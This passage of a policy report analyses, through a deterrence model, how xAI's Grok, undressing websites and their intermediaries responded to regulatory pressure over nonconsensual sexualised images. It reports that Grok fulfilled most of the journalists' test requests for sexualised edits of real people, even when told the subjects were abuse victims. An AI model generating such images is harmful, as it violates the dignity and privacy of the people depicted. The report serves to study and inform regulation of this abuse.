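The French government complained on 2 January that Grok was producing "clearly illegal" sexual content and said this might breach the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain (Ofcom, 2026). That day, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers.

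Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on the 11th. OPB presents this paywall as a response to those bans, but the paywall came first, so the bans could have influenced only later restrictions. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported another by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on the 14th. Late that day X announced its broader restrictions.

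| Date | Restriction | Pressure shortly before | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users can make or edit images with Grok on X | French complaint; Ofcom's deadline | The same edits for paying users; the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January 2026 | Nobody can use Grok's account on X to edit real people into revealing clothing | Blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia; investigations by Ofcom and California | The separate app and website |
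| 14 January 2026 | Nobody can use Grok on X to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear, in countries where this is illegal | As above | Other countries; the separate app and website |
| By October 2026 | X consistently hides age-restricted pornography from accounts that have not proved their age | Concerns that Ofcom raised during its investigation | Pornography for verified adults |

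The dates fit deterrence well. X introduced the paywall on the day it had to answer Ofcom, and added the block on editing two days after Ofcom opened a case that could cost it £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. California's announcement came only hours before the block on editing. A block covering every user takes time to build, so the announcement probably hurried X along at most.

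The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, opened its own case on 26 January, after both rounds of limits (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). European officials had already been complaining for weeks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes X's move from a paywall to a general block to pressure from European regulators.

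The effect of pressure on the app stores is harder to judge. Three US senators asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok. On the day of the second round, Grok was still fifth among the free apps in Apple's store, according to Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*. The possibility of removal may still have worried xAI, because Apple could have cut Grok off from iPhone users overnight.

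Public anger did not show up as lost customers. X's owner boasted of growth during the worst of the scandal, and according to company filings, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March 2026. The estimate for late 2025 was 83.5 million, and although the two figures come from different methods, they give no sign that users left. In the simple model of an operator's choice, the term for departing customers was therefore close to zero or even negative. Anger probably had its effect by making government officials act.

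Moral objection is a weaker explanation for the restrictions. xAI could have stopped Grok from undressing strangers in images before adding it to X, as its competitors did with their products. On 14 January, as X prepared the restrictions, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which suggests he saw little to regret.

### Blocking by country

The January restrictions treated editing existing photographs differently from generating new pictures from a description. X barred all users worldwide from using Grok's account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But it blocked generating such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) confused the two, describing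 even the editing ban as limited to places where the images were illegal.

The same day, Musk described a similar approach to nudity in a post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). He said Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones, in line with R-rated films on Apple TV. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere according to local law.

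X treated local law as the limit for pictures generated from a description. One would expect this from an operator that responds to the threat of punishment, because it faces almost no legal risk in a country without a relevant law. Someone who thought it wrong to make such pictures of real women would have no reason to allow them in one country and forbid them in another.

When Ofcom opened its case, it said that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. X could therefore satisfy Ofcom on this point without changing anything for users in countries where the images were legal. Civitai had complied with British law more bluntly, by blocking all users in the UK.

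The worldwide editing ban went further than any single regulator could demand. X may have concluded that a country-by-country ban would not work. Grok posted its edits publicly, so an image made in a country without a ban could immediately appear in Britain, possibly next to the victim's own post, and X would have had to hide it from viewers in every country that prohibited it. Anger had also focused on edited photographs, and a worldwide ban was easier to explain to the public. Embarrassment may have played a part too.

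There is a good argument for following local law on images of invented people and on political speech. If a company applied the strictest national rule everywhere, any government could decide what the rest of the world may make or see, including governments that ban political satire or gay characters. Most international companies follow local law for this reason. The argument is much weaker for sexualised pictures of a real person, who suffers the same harm wherever the user is.

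Jurisdiction also helps to explain why the separate app mattered. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI fell outside its powers in this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The duties Ofcom was enforcing apply to services where users share content with one another, such as X, but may not apply to a chatbot that replies privately to one person. The January restrictions were concentrated on X, which Ofcom could punish, while the separate app went on undressing people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. xAI introduced those restrictions before Ofcom's decision, but its lawyers may have read the law the same way. Another possible explanation is that X's images got more attention because they were public.

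### Tests of the limits

According to The Washington Times (2026), reports on 15 January, the day after the second round, suggested that the editing ban was not yet working. This could have been an ordinary delay in introducing it.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most systematic test of Grok by journalists. Nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images and told it that the people shown had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok edited photographs even after the reporters said the people in them were abuse victims. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests and 29 of 43 in a later round, while systems from OpenAI, Google and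 Meta refused comparable requests.

The compliance rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the rounds, but with so few requests the difference could be chance. The reporters were also looking for failures, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary users' requests succeed. The comparison with competitors is more informative, because it shows that an AI company could already refuse such requests.

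The reporters got their results mostly from Grok's private chatbot, and the flood of sexualised images from its public account had subsided. The restrictions therefore had the most effect where the images were publicly visible, as one would expect if X was deterred. The evidence does not fit this explanation perfectly, because MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, found that Grok's public account still undressed women for some paying users, though inconsistently.

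Ofcom then ran a behavioural audit in February and March, in which its researchers examined X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. It has not published detailed results.

### The paywall and the free-expression argument

xAI said that it had restricted the tools to subscribers to stop anonymous users from abusing them. This reason deserves to be taken seriously. A subscriber has to pay, which usually leaves a name and a card number, so a person who makes an illegal image runs a greater risk of being caught. By deterrence theory, that should put some people off. A paywall also cuts the number of users, because most people don't pay. No published estimate covers the five days when the paywall was the only restriction, so nobody knows how much either effect reduced the abuse.

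Virginia wrote in its lawsuit that the paywall had not stopped users from making the images and "simply made that generation profitable". The D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists the 35 attorneys general who asked xAI in January to delete the images, act against users who had made illegal ones and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. They also wanted proof that the new safeguards did more than put the abuse behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*.

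The critics are right that the paywall alone forbade nothing, since a subscriber could ask for the same edits on 10 January as a free user could on the 8th. In the model's terms, X kept the revenue from the use and may have increased it. MaxiDed, the bulletproof host, similarly charged more for servers that allowed riskier uses. But the paywall was the sole restriction for only five days, and the editing ban covered subscribers too, so if X had planned to sell undressed photographs, it soon dropped the plan.

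Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported Musk's broader defence, that his critics were looking for an "excuse for censorship". The strongest argument for this view is that the remedies restrict much more than the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely, including for people who had never used it to undress anyone in images. A British court order blocking X would cut off a network that millions use for news and political argument. Ofcom says such orders would be a significant step because they would affect access to services and information in Britain. It also says it does not tell platforms which posts to remove.

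Free expression is not a good argument for letting strangers undress people in edited images. A picture of a neighbour edited into underwear adds almost nothing to public debate, and it can drive the neighbour off the platform. X accepted part of that conclusion when it banned the edits worldwide. Free expression is a reason to prefer narrow restrictions to national blocks. X eventually introduced narrow restrictions, and the blocks may have helped to bring them about.

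### Investigations and lawsuits to December 2026

Government pressure has led to many proceedings but few results. The European Commission was still investigating on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle wrote that day that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of the reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as "low risk". A Commission official said in January that X's restrictions had not convinced the Commission.

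The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other failings, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An operator who can count on the American government's help against European fines has less to fear from them. Even so, X restricted Grok while Washington and Brussels were already disputing the earlier fine, so American support did not remove the threat altogether.

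British regulators have also got X to fix a fault separate from the Grok scandal. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some age-restricted pornography on X was open to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and in October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of its case without making findings. Ofcom continued to investigate whether X had protected people from illegal content, and had not yet issued provisional findings.

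Ofcom's handling gives X a reason to correct particular faults promptly, but it also means that X may never face a penalty for them. Booter operators never had a similar arrangement.

In June, Canada's privacy regulator found that Grok had broken the country's privacy law by enabling deepfakes made without consent (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). In France, prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited by Vergnolle. If they are right, X stood to gain from the scandal, and the threat of punishment had to outweigh that gain too.

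In the United States, most legal action is in state and local courts. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, and three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over images that abusers made from school photographs. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, along with X and the renamed xAI companies. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. A thousand violations at Oregon's maximum would cost $25 million, but Oregon wants the court to count misleading statements, omissions and unfair practices rather than images.

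Consumer law can deter a company from announcing a ban it does not enforce, if a court can penalise it for breaking that promise. The company could respond by enforcing the ban, but it could also promise less. Oregon claims that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. If the court accepts that claim, promising less would not be enough to avoid liability.

The company's answer in November was much more solemn than "legacy media lies". The company called protecting children "non-negotiable" and said software checks every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. It blamed people who had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get round its safeguards. In July xAI had gone further by suing a user over sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

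Users asked for the images, and many may have committed crimes by doing so. A lawsuit against one of them may deter others. But the complaint that users circumvented the safeguards does not describe the first days of January well, because Grok was then fulfilling plain requests in public and xAI had not yet added the restrictions. xAI also made the images on its own computers, much as Matthew Gatrel's servers launched the attacks that his booter customers ordered.

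### Whether the limits have lasted

Neither X nor xAI has announced that it is lifting the January restrictions, but enforcement has been uneven throughout. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit deepfakes. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before they sued in November.

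The promise may have become narrower. X's January rule covered images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. In November the company said that Grok refuses to make *explicit* images of minors or real people. A picture of a colleague in a bikini would break the January rule but might not count as explicit. The change could be loose drafting, since the company was responding to lawsuits about the worst images.

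New lawsuits, Ofcom's investigation and the EU's ban on AI undressing tools, which took effect in early December, have kept up the pressure throughout the period, so it is not yet clear what the operator would do without it. If the January restrictions were a response to that pressure, the inconsistent results in November are a poor sign, because they came while several governments were still watching.

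## Undressing apps and their consent rules

xAI could stop Grok's public account from undressing people and still have a chatbot to sell. The operators of undressing apps sell little else. A customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and a website, phone app or Telegram bot returns a fake nude. Many of these services tell customers to get the person's consent first, but none of the sites that researchers have examined checks whether they did.

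### Images sold by credit

Most undressing sites offer a few free images, then charge for credits or a subscription. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 popular sites in July 2024. Free nudes were blurred or heavily watermarked, so customers had to pay for a usable one. An image cost 31 cents on average on the cheapest paid plans. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women, and nine could also place the person in a sexual scene. Eight paid affiliates to bring in customers, usually 25 to 50 per cent of sales, and five let other sellers build their own services on the same model.

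The market has probably grown since, though the counts are hard to compare. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, found 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. These include face-swapping sites and general image editors without safeguards, whose visitors may have come for something else.

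Income is harder to establish. One site in the survey claims to have paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million, at up to 40 per cent of revenue. If that is true, affiliates alone brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. But the site publishes the claim to recruit affiliates, so its operators have a reason to exaggerate.

### What the rules require and what sites check

Gibson and colleagues went through each site as a new customer would, but uploaded no photographs. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the forum 4chan, calls their work the first systematic audit of paid undressing services. After that audit, the Dutch foundation Offlimits tested ten sites with AI-generated pictures of two adults and two children, and published the results in *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked at whether sites check the customer's age.

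| Survey | Consent of the person pictured | Pictures of minors | Customer's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, 20 sites, July 2024 | 10 require it in their terms, and 7 of those also mention it elsewhere; none verifies it | 7 forbid them, only in their terms | 14 ask customers to confirm that they are adults |
| Offlimits, 10 sites, November 2025 | None checks | At least 2 refused a test picture; most did not | None verifies it |
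| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 163 sites reachable from the UK, April 2026 | Not examined | Not examined | 2 verify it, 61 ask for a click, 100 do nothing |

British law had required sites with pornography to verify customers' ages since July 2025. That November, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, an operator of undressing sites, £50,000 for failing to do so. Nearly all the sites in the last row still had no real check five months later, so the fine seems to have deterred few other operators. Another 18 of the Institute's 181 sites could not be reached from Britain. Some may have blocked British visitors, and others may have been offline.

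Operators often contradict their consent rules in their advertising. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) names nine operators or pairs of operators and alleges that six of them claimed to require consent but accepted any picture. One of the six promised customers that they could "see anybody nude". Another advertised its site as a way to get a woman's nudes without "wasting time taking her out on dates".

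Some sites also say that customers are responsible for the pictures they upload. Booter operators made the same excuse with their permission clauses, and it has the same weakness here. Offlimits points out that the sites generate the nude images themselves and store them on their own servers.

The four tests suggest that the consent rules are legal cover. Half the sites had such rules in July 2024, before San Francisco filed the first major lawsuit against such operators. The rules are worded generally, and nobody enforces them.

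Undressing sites could actually verify consent. Gibson and colleagues suggest copying lawful pornography companies, which verify performers' identity documents, compare faces with the documents, and have staff review uploads. A site that did this would pay for the reviews and lose every sale in which the woman did not know about the picture. Nobody has measured how many sales that would be, and some customers may want to alter pictures of themselves or of a willing partner. But the sites' advertising suggests that operators expect most customers to want pictures of people who have not consented.

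If four in five sales depended on the absence of consent, then under the simple model of an operator's choice, only an expected loss of more than 80 per cent of revenue would justify a check. An operator facing a loss that large might as well close the site and open another. New laws can further weaken the incentive to check. As Masnick and Moody note in *nudification*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Minnesota's ban on undressing tools does not require that the image be nonconsensual, so a site that checked consent could still break the law.

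### ClothOff's claims about minors

ClothOff, one of the best-known undressing sites, promised to "undress anyone". A 17-year-old from New Jersey sued its alleged operators in October 2025, saying that a classmate had used the site in 2023 to undress her in a photograph taken at the beach. Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025) reports that the family claims the site lacked safeguards to prevent such images. New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reports another allegation in the lawsuit, that people used ClothOff in September 2023 to make sexual images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17.

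ClothOff told Fox News that making child sexual abuse material with its service was "technically impossible". It also said it blocked any attempt to make images of "non-consenting individuals", according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The second claim is hard to believe, because a site cannot know whether someone consents without asking them, and San Francisco alleges that ClothOff accepted any picture.

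San Francisco's complaint accuses five operators of failing to detect pictures of children, but describes ClothOff as making images of adults. ClothOff may have added a filter after 2023. Even so, the "technically impossible" claim about minors is probably an exaggeration, because software that estimates age from a photograph makes mistakes, especially with teenagers.

Accounts of who owns the site also differ. San Francisco attributes it to Sol Ecom, a Florida company with an office address in Los Angeles. The New Jersey family is suing a company in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, whom a Guardian investigation had linked to ClothOff. The two accounts could both be right if one company collects the money and another runs the service, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at a different undressing business.

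ClothOff appeared to have closed by March 2025, when the city attorney reported that none of Sol Ecom's sites seemed accessible. But Indicator found that its main address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Either the site had come back or it had blocked only some visitors. X, Discord, Google and YouTube had banned it by 2026, but there are no reports that it began checking consent.

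### San Francisco's lawsuit

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024. People had visited these sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). He relied on a California law against unlawful business practices, which let him sue over breaches of other laws, including those on child pornography and on sharing intimate images without consent.

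Many of the defendants lived abroad. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the city had an "uphill battle" but could win by default if the defendants ignored the case. A court could then order domain registrars, hosts and payment processors to cut off the sites.

The city had some success before it reached that stage. By March 2025 it was pursuing 22 sites, and 15 appeared to be inaccessible. In June, Pena (2025) reported in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* that ten of the original 16 had shut down. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) more cautiously describes the ten as offline or no longer accessible in California, so some may have blocked only users in that state.

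One operator, Briver, paid $100,000 and agreed never again to run a site that makes nonconsensual deepfake pornography. In February, Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) reported that a second defendant had settled, that the city expected default judgments against three companies, and that the number of closed sites had risen to 11, "at least in California".

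It is hard to tell how many of these closures were due to deterrence. The city counts sites that some domain registrars helped it take down together with sites whose operators may have closed them or blocked California to escape the lawsuit. None of the city's announcements describes an operator that stayed open and began to verify consent.

Before the lawsuit, in or after May 2024, two of the defendants moved the undressing feature from their pornography generator to a new site and assured customers that the functions and prices would stay the same. Civitai later separated its adult content in a similar way to protect its card payments. The two defendants may have wanted to protect their main site, but by March 2025 neither of their sites was accessible.

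Itai Tech, the company that Ofcom fined, may also have kept operating. It is one of the three defendants facing default judgments, and its registered office is in Norwich, England. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one of the busiest undressing sites was registered both at a home in Norwich and in Belize, with terms governed by Estonian law. The Institute did not name the site, but if it belongs to Itai Tech, the company stayed in business despite the fine and a lawsuit that it apparently ignored.

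The city has since turned to app stores. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026) reports that in July Chiu demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five. A month earlier, the Institute had found that its usual search terms no longer brought up undressing apps in either store, so the stores had evidently made the apps harder to find without removing all of them.

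Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) warned that the case could also lead to broader First Amendment challenges.

### Rules about minors may be different

Some operators that ignore their own rules on consent may still enforce their rules on minors, because the criminal penalties for sexual images of children are much heavier. Dutch law, for example, treats a fake nude of a minor as child pornography, and Offlimits argues that a site that makes one may count as its producer. The heavier penalties give an operator who already risks punishment for images of adults a good reason to refuse images of children, an effect Stigler described as marginal deterrence.

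Two of the ten sites that Offlimits tested refused a picture of a young-looking person, but none of the ten checked consent. Under its terms, one of the two would ban users who made explicit images of minors and report them to the authorities.

San Francisco's complaint shows a similar division. The city alleges that 14 of the 22 sites made images of adults and that the other eight made images of both adults and children. By March 2025, seven of those eight appeared inaccessible, compared with eight of the 14. One would expect this if operators feared child pornography charges more. But registrars may also have acted faster against sites that undressed children, and seven of the eight inaccessible sites in the larger group were attributed to a single company, Sol Ecom.

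Another explanation is that a rule on minors is cheaper to enforce than a consent rule. Software can estimate someone's age from a photograph, but it cannot determine whether they consented. A site can therefore block many pictures of children without asking customers anything, while a consent check would interrupt every sale. Heavier penalties and cheaper enforcement both favour a rule on minors, and the evidence does not separate their effects.

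Such enforcement is uncommon. Most of the sites in the Dutch test produced nude images of the invented children. Gibson and colleagues found that fewer sites had a written rule against pictures of minors (seven) than one on consent (ten), although such a rule is easy to write. Perhaps some operators would rather not mention children at all. San Francisco accuses several operators of failing to use available technology to detect minors, which suggests that even severe penalties do little to deter operators who think nobody will catch them.

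### The companies that keep the sites running

Undressing sites depend on intermediaries that also serve ordinary businesses. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites for Indicator in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. They also made what they believe was the first estimate of the sites' combined turnover, and concluded that the sites were making millions.

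The later survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites it covered and that Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. The Institute emphasises that these companies may not know what their customers are doing. It also warns that this concentration is less useful to regulators than it looks, because operators can quickly switch suppliers.

Payment companies have less influence over these sites than they had over Civitai. Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. The Institute studied 28 sites more closely and found that payments that looked like card purchases often passed through cryptocurrency companies. At least four of the sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruited people to receive customers' payments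 in their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut, and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Like the booter operators, these sites changed how they collected money and kept selling the same product. A partial restriction would not satisfy a payment company that objects to the entire product. Intermediaries could demand proof of consent, but few undressing sites could provide it and keep most of their customers.

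### Meta and CrushAI

CrushAI's operators found customers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 Meta, which owns both, sued the Hong Kong company Joy Timeline over the advertisements. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Meta would also share information about such advertisers with other technology companies. According to Indicator, Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded Meta's advertising review.

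According to Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025), Meta is claiming $289,200 from Joy Timeline for placing what Meta says were more than 87,000 prohibited ads, or just over $3 an ad. Meta also wants an injunction against further advertising on its platforms. Even if Meta wins, Joy Timeline could still run undressing sites and advertise them elsewhere.

CrushAI had apparently closed before Meta sued. Bellingcat found at least 23 domains using the name Crushmate, one of CrushAI's brands. By June, all were offline or showed an "under maintenance" notice after login. An unnamed representative said the team had decided to close "several months" before the US Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. But a Crushmate site and its X profile were still accessible in April 2025, when Congress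 passed the law. The profile disappeared in May.

The timing of the closure fits several pressures. The news site 404 Media had exposed CrushAI's ads in January, a US senator had then written to Meta about them, and the new law followed. The lawsuit came too late to explain the closure, though Meta may have threatened to sue earlier. The operators also had limited income to protect. A trademark application included a screenshot of 4,563 payments, worth about $45,600 if all were for the $9.99 subscription. Joy Timeline went on buying domains until at least May 2025, but none of the new ones appeared to be undressing sites.

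Meta continued to carry ads for other undressing tools. The Institute found more than 600 identical ads aimed at British users between April and July 2025. After 10 September, Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram.

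## Ways regulators can push operators further

Meta's lawsuit over adverts for CrushAI threatened that service's marketing but did not target undressing tools themselves. In 2026 the United States, Britain and the European Union began enforcing laws against fake intimate images or the tools that make them. Regulators can also influence other things operators weigh, such as their access to suppliers, their income and their chance of getting caught.

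Each lever changes one of the quantities in the simple model of an operator's choice, and most have side effects.

### Three laws on fake intimate images

| Law | What it does | In force from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Makes platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | 19 May 2026 | $53,088 per violation |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 99 | Makes it a crime to make or supply an undressing tool | 29 June 2026 | 3 years in prison |
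| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Forbids AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in May 2025 to publish intimate images without consent, with up to two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. A duty to remove such images took effect a year later. It applies to services that mainly carry users' own posts and to sites that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images, as FTC (2026) explains in a letter to operators. Covered operators must give victims a way to request removal, then take down the image and any known identical copies.

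The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. On 20 May 2026, as its first step, it sent warning letters to 12 undressing sites because they appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. The FTC gave the sites 48 hours to get in touch but did not formally find that any had broken the law.

This was a weak threat to an undressing site, because the site could comply by adding a form for removal requests and keep all its revenue. The customer receives the fake nude and may then share it around a school, so the victim often cannot know which site made it. The site may also have nothing on display to remove.

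The duty matters more for social networks, where the images spread, but it may lead them to remove too much. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a removal request is valid. If the FTC punished every failure, ignoring the request would cost the platform $531 on average, far more than it earns from one post. The Act has no comparable penalty for deleting a lawful picture. The FTC will not pursue every failure, so the pressure on platforms is weaker than this example implies, but all of it is towards deletion.

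Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets the tools by making it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was for making such images, so an undressing site gains little by calling itself a photo editor, the way booters called themselves stress testers. Directors and managers who consent to the offence can go to prison too. The law also applies to British nationals and British companies abroad, so a company registered in Norwich cannot escape it by renting servers elsewhere, but an operator in Minsk is much harder to reach. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026.

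The British offence also has a defence for operators who prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop the tool from making intimate images without the person's consent. This rewards partial restriction, which is unusual among the pressures on undressing sites. A general image editor with good filters could use the defence, but a site that only mentions consent in its terms probably could not.

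Minnesota's ban on undressing tools has no exception for consent, and xAI sued in July to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) calls undressing apps bad and says people should shun them, but thinks the law is far too broad.

The EU's ban is the most detailed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, covers systems intended to make the forbidden images, as well as general systems that can easily and foreseeably be used to make them and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. It lists examples of safeguards, including filters, refusal training and abuse detection, and treats them as adequate only if they match current best practice and demonstrably reduce the risk. A system intended for making intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown, which none of the undressing sites in earlier surveys had.

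The regulation covers realistic images that show a person's genitals, exposed buttocks or breasts, or a sexual act, but specifically excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. Many of the bikini pictures that X banned in January 2026 would therefore be lawful under the EU ban. The company's narrower promise in November, to refuse "explicit" images, is close to the EU's rule. A company that restricts a use only under pressure has little reason to go further than the law requires.

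### Early enforcement and small fines

Undressing sites had more than four months' notice of the EU ban, which was published in July, but most made no visible changes. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that researchers commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular sites still online on the afternoon of 2 December. Together the ten had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

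A single afternoon is too short to judge a law, but the sites' inaction fits Beccaria's view that people discount a punishment they expect to escape. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. If it was the site with a Norwich address that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described, its operators had also risked prison in Britain since June, and the EU ban may not be why it went down.

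The fines are also weak against small operators. The maximum for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A site with sales of €1 million a year therefore risks at most €70,000, less than a month's revenue. An operator that earns almost all its revenue from undressing people would do better to pay the fine than to stop, even if the fine were certain.

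Authorities could fine the same site repeatedly or, as a much bigger threat, order it off the market. But they have to be able to find the operator. Fines are suited to companies such as xAI, which have large revenues, offices in Europe and other products to sell.

### Duties on app stores, hosts and payment companies

Regulators can avoid having to find operators by putting duties on the companies that serve them. In the model, this raises the chance that such a company will stop serving an operator because of a particular use.

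The EU has started with the largest companies. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of undressing apps. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms to reduce risks. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. But by the middle of the year, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's usual search terms no longer found them in either store, while the websites still had tens of millions of visitors. Search engines, advertising and hosting may now matter more than app stores.

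Under Britain's Crime and Policing Act, a host that stores an undressing tool for a customer commits no offence if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly after finding out. The definition of an internet service provider is broad enough to include a model repository such as Hugging Face. A charity or the police can therefore put pressure on an indifferent host by sending it a clear notice, after which it may commit an offence if it does not remove the tool promptly.

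This rule also gives hosts a reason not to check what they host, as the CyberBunker judgment did. The problem is smaller for undressing sites, which advertise openly and are easy to report. It is harder for repositories, because a small add-on that reproduces an actress's face can be used to make fan art or pornography, and it is unclear whether a reasonable person would call that file an undressing tool.

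The Act also requires online services to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again. AI chatbots are set to come under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). That would close the gap that kept xAI out of Ofcom's investigation of X.

Strict duties can harm people who have done nothing wrong. After new British restrictions on pornography, platforms removed large amounts of material and tightened their reviews, and sex workers feared the law could criminalise consensual work, according to IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026).

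Payment companies, by contrast, have no specific duty under either the British offence or the EU ban. They act on their own rules and under informal pressure from officials, and customers such as Civitai have few rights against them.

A fairer system could require payment companies to say which content they object to, give notice before ending a contract and accept independent review. The Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give users reasons for removing their content and platforms to handle complaints, but those duties do not apply to payment processing. In March 2025 the British government announced that banks and payment companies would generally have to give 90 days' notice and a clear explanation before ending contracts agreed on or after 28 April 2026.

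Due process for operators could make pressure on them more effective. An operator has little reason to give up profitable uses if its payment processor may drop it anyway. If it has a written list of objections and three months to address them, it can expect to keep its account by complying. However, a fraudulent site could use the notice period to move its money and find another processor, so any such rule needs an exception for suspected crime.

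### Removing the income from one kind of victim

Regulators can also try to reduce the revenue from a harmful use. In January 2025, for example, Britain's Home Office proposed banning ransom payments by all public bodies, including hospitals, councils and schools, and by operators of critical infrastructure. Central government departments were already barred from paying. Other victims would have to tell the authorities before paying.

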